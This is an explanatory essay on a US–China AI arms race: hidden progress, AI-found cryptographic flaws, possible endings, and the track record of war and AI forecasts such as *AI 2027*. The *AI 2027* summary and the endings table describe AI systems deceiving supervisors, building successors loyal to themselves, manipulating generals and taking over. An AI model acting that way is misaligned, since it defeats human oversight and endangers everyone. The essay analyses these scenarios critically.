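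Released products give foreign analysts a poor picture of how fast a company's AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), observes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress has barely accelerated. The acceleration is plain only when the data include the company's internal models.

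A Chinese official who reads METR's assessment therefore learns that an American company may be moving twice as fast as before, but cannot judge from it whether this will last. There is a good reason for the redactions, since they keep Anthropic's methods from its competitors, but they also leave foreign governments with an alarming conclusion they cannot check. After Sputnik, American leaders similarly knew that Soviet rockets worked but not how many there were.

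### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, and lets a computer confirm who sent them. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to switch to different systems. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

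OpenAI and Anthropic did not name an algorithm and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The US government's warnings on 2 December were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies jointly saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, separately described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. After an American briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

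A rival could infer from these few facts that the weaknesses exist and that current AI can find them, so it would know that a search can succeed. Similarly, physicists everywhere knew after Hiroshima at least that an atomic bomb would work. The announcement also says that the new American standards against quantum computers are safe because they rest on different mathematics, which directs attention to the older systems they are meant to replace. Both companies have moved up their switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would hardly do if they expected the secret to last a decade.

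The separate discoveries suggest that others could repeat them. After two successes in two attempts, Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for guessing from few cases, gives the next attempt a three-in-four chance of success. That is probably too high, since a company that searched and found nothing would not have announced it. But secret work in the same field has been repeated before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key cryptography in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret for 24 years, yet three researchers in Massachusetts independently invented the same system in 1977.

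The rival could not tell whether American spies were already using the weaknesses to read its messages. It would be prudent to assume they might be, and to change its most sensitive systems first. If it feared for the links to its nuclear forces, it might also risk giving junior officers more freedom to launch.

The United States also doesn't know whether a Chinese lab has made the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI observe that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese company that made the discovery would have little reason to announce it, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. If the government learned of a mathematical weakness this way, it could keep it secret for its spies to use. Any advantage either country has will shrink as the other adopts the new cryptographic standards, which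 are public and available to both.

### Choices that nobody has made yet

In the 1980s Western analysts could count Soviet missiles fairly well, but the end of the nuclear arms race depended on who led the Soviet Union, which satellite photographs could not show. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, then took over and within three years had signed a treaty that scrapped a whole class of missiles. Economic trouble would have pressed any Soviet leader to save money, but Chernenko might have acted differently had he lived longer.

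The beliefs of today's leaders matter in the same way, whether or not they are true. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who means this literally has reason to accept much greater danger than one who expects years of gradual competition. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if no such strike would work.

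Companies make choices that used to belong to governments, including how much rivals can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the company's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Anthropic had redacted similar information weeks earlier, then published its own loss curve on 4 December.

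Companies may also choose to slow down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that each developer stop at agreed levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to continue. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss, which does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic points out that companies under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could spend the pause finding better ways to train. The limit might then affect how AI improves more than how quickly it does so. Nobody can know whether companies would keep to the limit if a competitor were about to overtake them.

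The outcome also depends partly on luck, because a breakthrough could come in the last weeks of a cautious administration or the first weeks of a reckless one, and theories of arms races can't be used to predict which. Taiwan is due to elect a president in January 2028, and the next American president takes office in January 2029. By then METR's time horizon would be about 12 times as long as in December 2026 on the slower trend and about 135 times as long on the faster one.

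### How the unknowns combine

In Richardson's equations, a slight change in how strongly two states react to each other can determine whether their arms race ever levels off. The unknowns in an AI race can also magnify each other. For example, faster progress makes a rival's capabilities harder to judge, because intelligence goes out of date sooner. Suppose a spy's estimate of a rival's best model takes six months to reach the people who need it. By then, the rival's best model will be 1.8 times as capable if capability doubles every seven months, and 3.2 times as capable if it doubles every 3.6 months.

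Kempkey and colleagues find several such links between small wars and larger dangers. For example, shorter decision times appear on more than one of their routes to disaster. They did not model how the routes affect each other, and they point out that adding up the separate estimates could therefore understate or overstate the total danger. The dangers may reinforce each other, or those with a common cause may be counted twice.

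The table below shows how pace, balance and visibility might combine. "Attack" means a state striking first could disable most of its rival's forces, and "visible" means each side can judge the other's AI fairly well. Robert Jervis drew up a similar scheme of four worlds in 1978, based on the offence-defence balance and whether states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The endings come from judgement, not data, and others are possible in every row.

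| Pace | Advantage | Rival's AI | Most likely ending | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Attack | Visible | Preventive attack | The state behind can see its last good chance passing |
| Fast | Attack | Hidden | Outright victory | The leader can strike before anyone knows how far ahead it is |
| Fast | Defence | Visible | Stalemate | Each side sees and copies the other's gains, and neither can use them |
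| Fast | Defence | Hidden | Loss of control | Nobody gains by attacking, but each side skips tests for fear of an unseen lead |
| Slow | Attack | Visible | Settlement | Both sides are afraid, and they have time to negotiate and check |
| Slow | Attack | Hidden | Accidental war | Forces stay on alert for years, and each side guesses at the other's intentions |
| Slow | Defence | Visible | Stalemate | Both sides feel safe enough to go on without a treaty |
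| Slow | Defence | Hidden | Wide spread of the weapons | The rivals cannot verify limits, and cheap systems have years to reach others |

An analyst can be fairly sure about each unknown and still be unsure of the ending. If the analyst has an 80% chance of being right about each of the three, and the errors are independent, the chance of picking the right row is about 51%. If the ending in that row has an even chance of happening, the chance that the analyst picks the right row and its ending happens is about 26%.

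Visibility is the easiest of the three for governments to change, but more of it isn't always safer. When progress is slow and attack has the advantage, openness makes a settlement likely where an accident would otherwise be likely. When progress is fast, openness may show the weaker state that it has to attack soon. Governments that want to be open with each other therefore have a reason to start before progress speeds up, or to slow it down first.

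### Geography, industry and nuclear weapons

Some people would say that this overstates AI's importance, because the things that have usually decided wars between great powers change slowly and are easy to observe. The width of the Pacific is fixed. Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's commercial tonnage and American yards well under 1%, and software can't reverse that in a few years. In 1942 the main Allies had about twice the economic output of the Axis powers, which helped them survive some very bad decisions. Above all, the United States and China will both still have nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that cheap countermeasures can protect those weapons, neither country can conquer the other, even with better AI.

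This is a good argument for ruling some outcomes out. If nuclear deterrence holds, outright victory is very unlikely, a preventive attack is much harder to justify, and a long stalemate is the natural outcome to expect. Anyone who predicts that a six-month lead in AI will decide who rules the world has to explain why these obstacles would fail.

The argument applies much less to the other endings. Two nuclear powers can end up by accident in a war that neither can win. Their drones can spread to armed groups however wide the Pacific is, hackers can attack from overseas without a fleet, and an AI that its developers can't control is already inside the country that built it. The argument also assumes that AI will leave industry and deterrence roughly as they are, which is one of the points in dispute.

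Industrial strength takes time to matter, too. In May 1940 France and Britain together had economic resources comparable to Germany's, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks. China's shipyards would matter a great deal in a three-year war over Taiwan, but they could not replace a lost invasion fleet in time to save an operation that failed in its first month.

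## How good have forecasts of future wars and weapons been?

Nobody can measure how the unknowns in an AI race will combine, so people write scenarios, which are step-by-step stories of how events might unfold. Some are meant as forecasts, and others only explore what could happen. Writers have been making forecasts about new weapons for more than a century, so there is a record to check.

### Ivan Bloch and the trenches

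In 1898 Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder in the Russian Empire, published six volumes on the future of war. A shortened English version, titled *Is War Now Impossible?*, soon followed. He based his forecast on the new rifles, which fired fast and far and used smokeless powder that did not reveal the shooter's position. He calculated that men in trenches would have a fourfold advantage over infantry crossing open ground. He therefore expected both armies to dig in and a great war to drag on until hunger, debt and revolution decided it.

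Much of what Bloch predicted happened. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and revolutions broke out in Russia in 1917 and in Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1918. But he expected economies to collapse much sooner, and hoped governments would see this and not fight. Instead they kept fighting for four years by borrowing, printing money and rationing goods. He also underestimated artillery, which killed more soldiers than rifles did, and did not foresee tanks. By 1918 both sides had learned to break through trenches with short, accurate bombardments and small groups of infantry.

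Bloch did well because he worked from measurements such as rates of fire and the size of national debts. Many generals had the same facts but drew different conclusions from them. In 1904 and 1905 Japanese infantry captured Russian trenches in Manchuria with terrible casualties, and European officers concluded that determined attackers could still win.

### The bomber that would always get through

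In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Five years later, British planners estimated that a sixty-day German air attack would kill 600,000 people. They extrapolated from the casualties per ton of bombs in a few raids on London in the First World War. In the whole of the Second World War, German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians.

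Baldwin was right that air forces would build large bombers and attack cities with them. But in February 1935, just over two years after his speech, British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an approaching aircraft. By 1940 radar stations and a telephone network were guiding fighters towards German bombers. Such a defence can succeed without stopping every bomber. If it shoots down 5% on each raid, only about a fifth of the crews will survive thirty raids, and few air forces can bear such losses for long.

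Forecasters also misjudged what bombers could do once they arrived. In 1941 a British study of photographs found that only one in three crews that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. People in bombed cities mostly kept working. Exaggerated fear of air attack was one reason British leaders gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Baldwin's prediction became much closer to the truth after 1945, when a single bomber could destroy a city.

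### The nuclear war that did not come

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. About seven countries had them by the end of that decade, and nine have them now.

Kennedy was right that many industrial countries could have built a bomb. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked on one and stopped. American alliances gave some countries less reason to want their own weapons, American pressure stopped others, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made it harder to start a programme openly. Kennedy had said that nuclear weapons would spread widely unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, and his warning may have helped to prevent it.

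It is harder to say how wrong Snow was, because the world may have been much safer than he thought or just lucky. If the risk of nuclear war had been 2% a year since 1949, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of getting this far without one.

In all three cases people foresaw the weapon better than they foresaw what would counter it. The counter to the trench was partly a machine and partly a new way of fighting. For the bomber it was radar, and for the spread of nuclear weapons it was mostly diplomacy. The evidence that people foresee a weapon better than its use is more mixed, because Bloch predicted more accurately than most generals how armies would fight. Three famous cases also prove little, since people easily forget forecasts of machines that nobody ever built.

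### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) tried to measure accuracy instead of picking cases. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare made between 1991 and 2000, nearly all for the year 2020. The five sources included a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel. One forecast was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets.

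Ten senior scientists from the US Army then judged whether each technology existed. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true).

| Kind of technology | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
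| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |
| All 81 forecasts | 0.76 |

Forecasts about information scored 0.87 on average, and those about physical effects scored 0.65. A gap that large would rarely appear by chance. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications were right, compared with less than half of the others. The study's suggested explanation was that computers had already been getting cheaper and better at a steady rate, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is encouraging for forecasts of military AI, most of which is information technology, as long as the trend does not suddenly speed up or slow down.

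The overall figure of 0.76 makes the forecasts look better than they were. Another study put the accuracy of long-range technology forecasts at only 14%, but it required the technology to arrive close to the predicted date, within six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, left out statements that were too vague to judge, and turned "might be possible if research goes well" into "will be available". Some of the low scores are also misleading, because the list contains predictions that could not all be right. One source said that ground and air forces would not have laser weapons, and two others said that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft.

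A more serious problem is that the study did not count technologies that nobody predicted. An army that prepared for all 81 items could still lose to something not on the list. Kott and Perconti call such misses as serious as false predictions. They also set aside forecasts about how armies would fight. Their figures therefore show that people can often predict which machines will exist in twenty years, but not whether people can predict who will gain from them.

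### The open letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter on autonomous weapons. The letter has about 20,000 signatures, nearly 3,000 of them from AI and robotics researchers. It made three predictions that people can now check, though none had an exact date.

The first, that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, was right. UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, though it is unclear whether the drones chose any targets themselves. Drones that can finish an attack without an operator are now common in Ukraine.

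The letter's second prediction was that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Several powers did push ahead. Whether a race followed depends on the definition, and by Wallace's test of simultaneous abnormal spending, it has not. The prediction works better as a warning than as a forecast, because it had no deadline and no definition of a race, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The letter also left out part of what would drive the technology, since the most urgent demand for autonomy came from the jamming in Ukraine, not from a great power trying to get ahead.

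The third prediction was that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and available to everyone. This is half right, because small attack drones have spread as predicted, but people still pilot most of them. Governments have yet to begin negotiating the ban the letter called for.

### How *AI 2027* was built

The most widely read scenario of an AI race, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is far more specific, describing the next few years almost month by month. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people said AI might take over but few worked out what that would look like.

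The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and continued until they reached an ending. They threw the story away and started again several times. They drew on trends in computing, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 China begins merging its AI companies' research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By September OpenBrain has an AI better than any human researcher, and its safety team finds signs that the AI is working against the company. The Chinese project is two months behind. A committee of ten executives and officials must decide whether to stop using the AI.

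- *Race ending.* The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and the successor persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries fill up with robot factories and drones, then sign a peace agreement that the two AIs have secretly arranged for their own benefit. In 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.
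- *Slowdown ending.* The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of the AI, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the AI down. They build safer models whose reasoning people can read, while the government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power. Humans survive, but a small group of executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in history.

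The story's endings differ because of two changed votes. That is reasonable in a story about how much small events can matter, but it also shows that the team did not claim to know which ending was more likely.

The detail in *AI 2027* makes the scenario easier to check, but it can also easily lead readers to overestimate how likely the scenario is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break in relations for any reason is at least as likely as one that follows an invasion.

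### How its predictions have fared

The team has graded its own predictions several times. The table combines findings from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last row adds one further comparison.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
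| The leading company has sales of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of other companies in late 2025 | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about four months behind on one index |
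| China starts to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | The team had seen no sign of it by August |
| The Pentagon begins to hire the leading company directly in late 2026 | It had signed contracts with four AI companies by July 2025 |

In February 2026 the team judged that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the speed in the story. It averaged the scores by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75%. By August the team's estimate was 70 to 90%. One of the worst scores, for how much AI speeds up AI research, is partly due to a revised starting estimate. In a reply at Second Thoughts, the team explained that it had mainly changed its mind about how much AI was helping at the start.

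When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of it, were later. During 2025 they moved those medians later still. According to FutureSearch (2026), a group that had predicted slower progress from the start, they were moving towards its view. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

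The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole research staff sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

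Others changed their minds at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. But these forecasters were all reacting to one uncertain estimate about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately.

*AI 2027* was right about the general direction of AI, less accurate about its timing, and wrong about at least one important political decision. The events most relevant to an arms race cannot be checked yet, because the theft, the cyberattacks and the moves around Taiwan are all set in 2027. Aschenbrenner's forecasts have the same gap. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds AI companies' revenue running behind his prediction, but lists the intelligence explosion and the decisive advantage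 as pending. Accurate forecasts of test results and sales are some reason to take an author seriously, but they are little evidence that the author can predict what generals will do.

### Games of an AI race

Role-playing games are one way to explore those decisions. RAND's war game of a crisis at sea covered a few simulated weeks at most, whereas the game Intelligence Rising covers years of competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's organisers saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, trying to develop AI that would transform the world. They divide their money, researchers and chips between making AI stronger and making it safe, and they can spy, negotiate or fight.

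Teams stole each other's models or methods in game after game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. Companies told governments they cared about safety, then often neglected it. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Fighting over Taiwan interrupted the supply of chips, which slowed AI progress but did not stop it. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, which they usually did because a government forced its companies to. Rivals often deceived each other even after reaching an agreement.

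These results agree with much of the theory about races, but the game's designers knew the theory. They wrote the rules, chose how quickly AI improves, and wanted players to learn about catastrophic risks. Suppose that 30 of the 43 games had ended in fighting. An analyst could estimate that about 70% of games under these rules end that way. Playing more games would reduce the sampling error in that estimate, but it wouldn't show whether the rules resemble the real world.

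The results also depend on what the three senior organisers remembered when interviewed, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The players, too, had limited knowledge of the leaders they played. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that American players found it hard even to switch between playing presidents of different parties, and thinking like the Chinese leadership is unlikely to be easier for them.

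RAND's exercises on AGI are narrower. Participants play senior American officials advising the president during a crisis over advanced AI. The exercises can show where advisers disagree and which powers the government lacks, but they are not designed to show how China would respond.

### What scenarios are good for

Games and stories can prepare people for events without predicting them. Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played out a war with Japan more than a hundred times. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that nothing in the real war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. He was surely exaggerating, given Pearl Harbor, but the kamikaze attacks do show a limit of the games. The officers knew all about Japanese aircraft but did not imagine that pilots would deliberately crash them into ships.

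Businesses use scenarios in the same way. The oil company Shell had considered a sudden rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite this as the method's best-known success. Shell could plan its response without knowing that the crisis would come. Its success shows that the method can work, but companies have had less reason to publicise scenarios that proved useless, so the example doesn't show how often the method works.

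A government can test a plan for military AI against several possible outcomes. Fielding weapons faster would help if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, but it would make accidental war and loss of control more likely. Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships would do little against a rival determined to attack, but they have almost no downside and would help in any crisis that neither side wanted. A cautious government would start with measures that help in several outcomes and do no harm in the rest.

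Writing a scenario also reveals its author's assumptions. *AI 2027* has one American company well ahead of the rest. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) retells the story with two strong competitors only a month behind the leader, which is closer to reality. In that situation, no company can pause for long without falling behind, so slowing down requires agreement between companies as well as countries.

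In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the team thinks should happen. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the United States and China agree in this scenario to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the team, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan cannot be right or wrong as a forecast, but its success depends on inspections that the two countries have never tried.

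### Early signs of each ending

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often before one outcome than before the others. Suppose a preventive attack has a 5% chance, and a warning sign appears in 60% of the cases that lead to an attack and 20% of those that do not. Seeing the sign should raise the estimate to about 14%. An attack would still be unlikely, and a government that treated the sign as proof might start a war while trying to prevent one.

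The signs below follow from how each ending would come about. They are judgements, since no one has tested them.

| Ending | Early signs | What could make them misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental war | Rivals' uncrewed craft often damage each other, and commanders let them return fire without asking | Navies may simply be reporting more incidents |
| Outright victory | One country's companies stop selling their newest models, and its forces begin to track enemy submarines continuously | A company may hold back a model because it is unsafe or too expensive to run |
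| Preventive attack | Leaders say a rival's lead would be permanent, and someone repeatedly sabotages AI projects | Leaders also exaggerate to get money |
| Loss of control | AI systems deceive their supervisors in real work, and officials keep using them because they can't do without them | Better monitoring also finds more cases |
| Wide spread of the weapons | Armed groups use drones that choose their own targets | From the ground, a piloted drone looks the same |
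| Stalemate | Each side copies the other's improvements within months, and neither gains ground or concessions | One side may be hiding its best work |
| Settlement | Both governments admit inspectors or give up something they value | Promises are cheap, and a state may only want time to catch up |

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request (Choussat and Khoja, 2026, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*). This is a weak sign of a settlement between the US and China, because the request was for tools and neither government had given anything up. A much stronger sign would be an American offer to let Chinese inspectors into one large data centre if China did the same.
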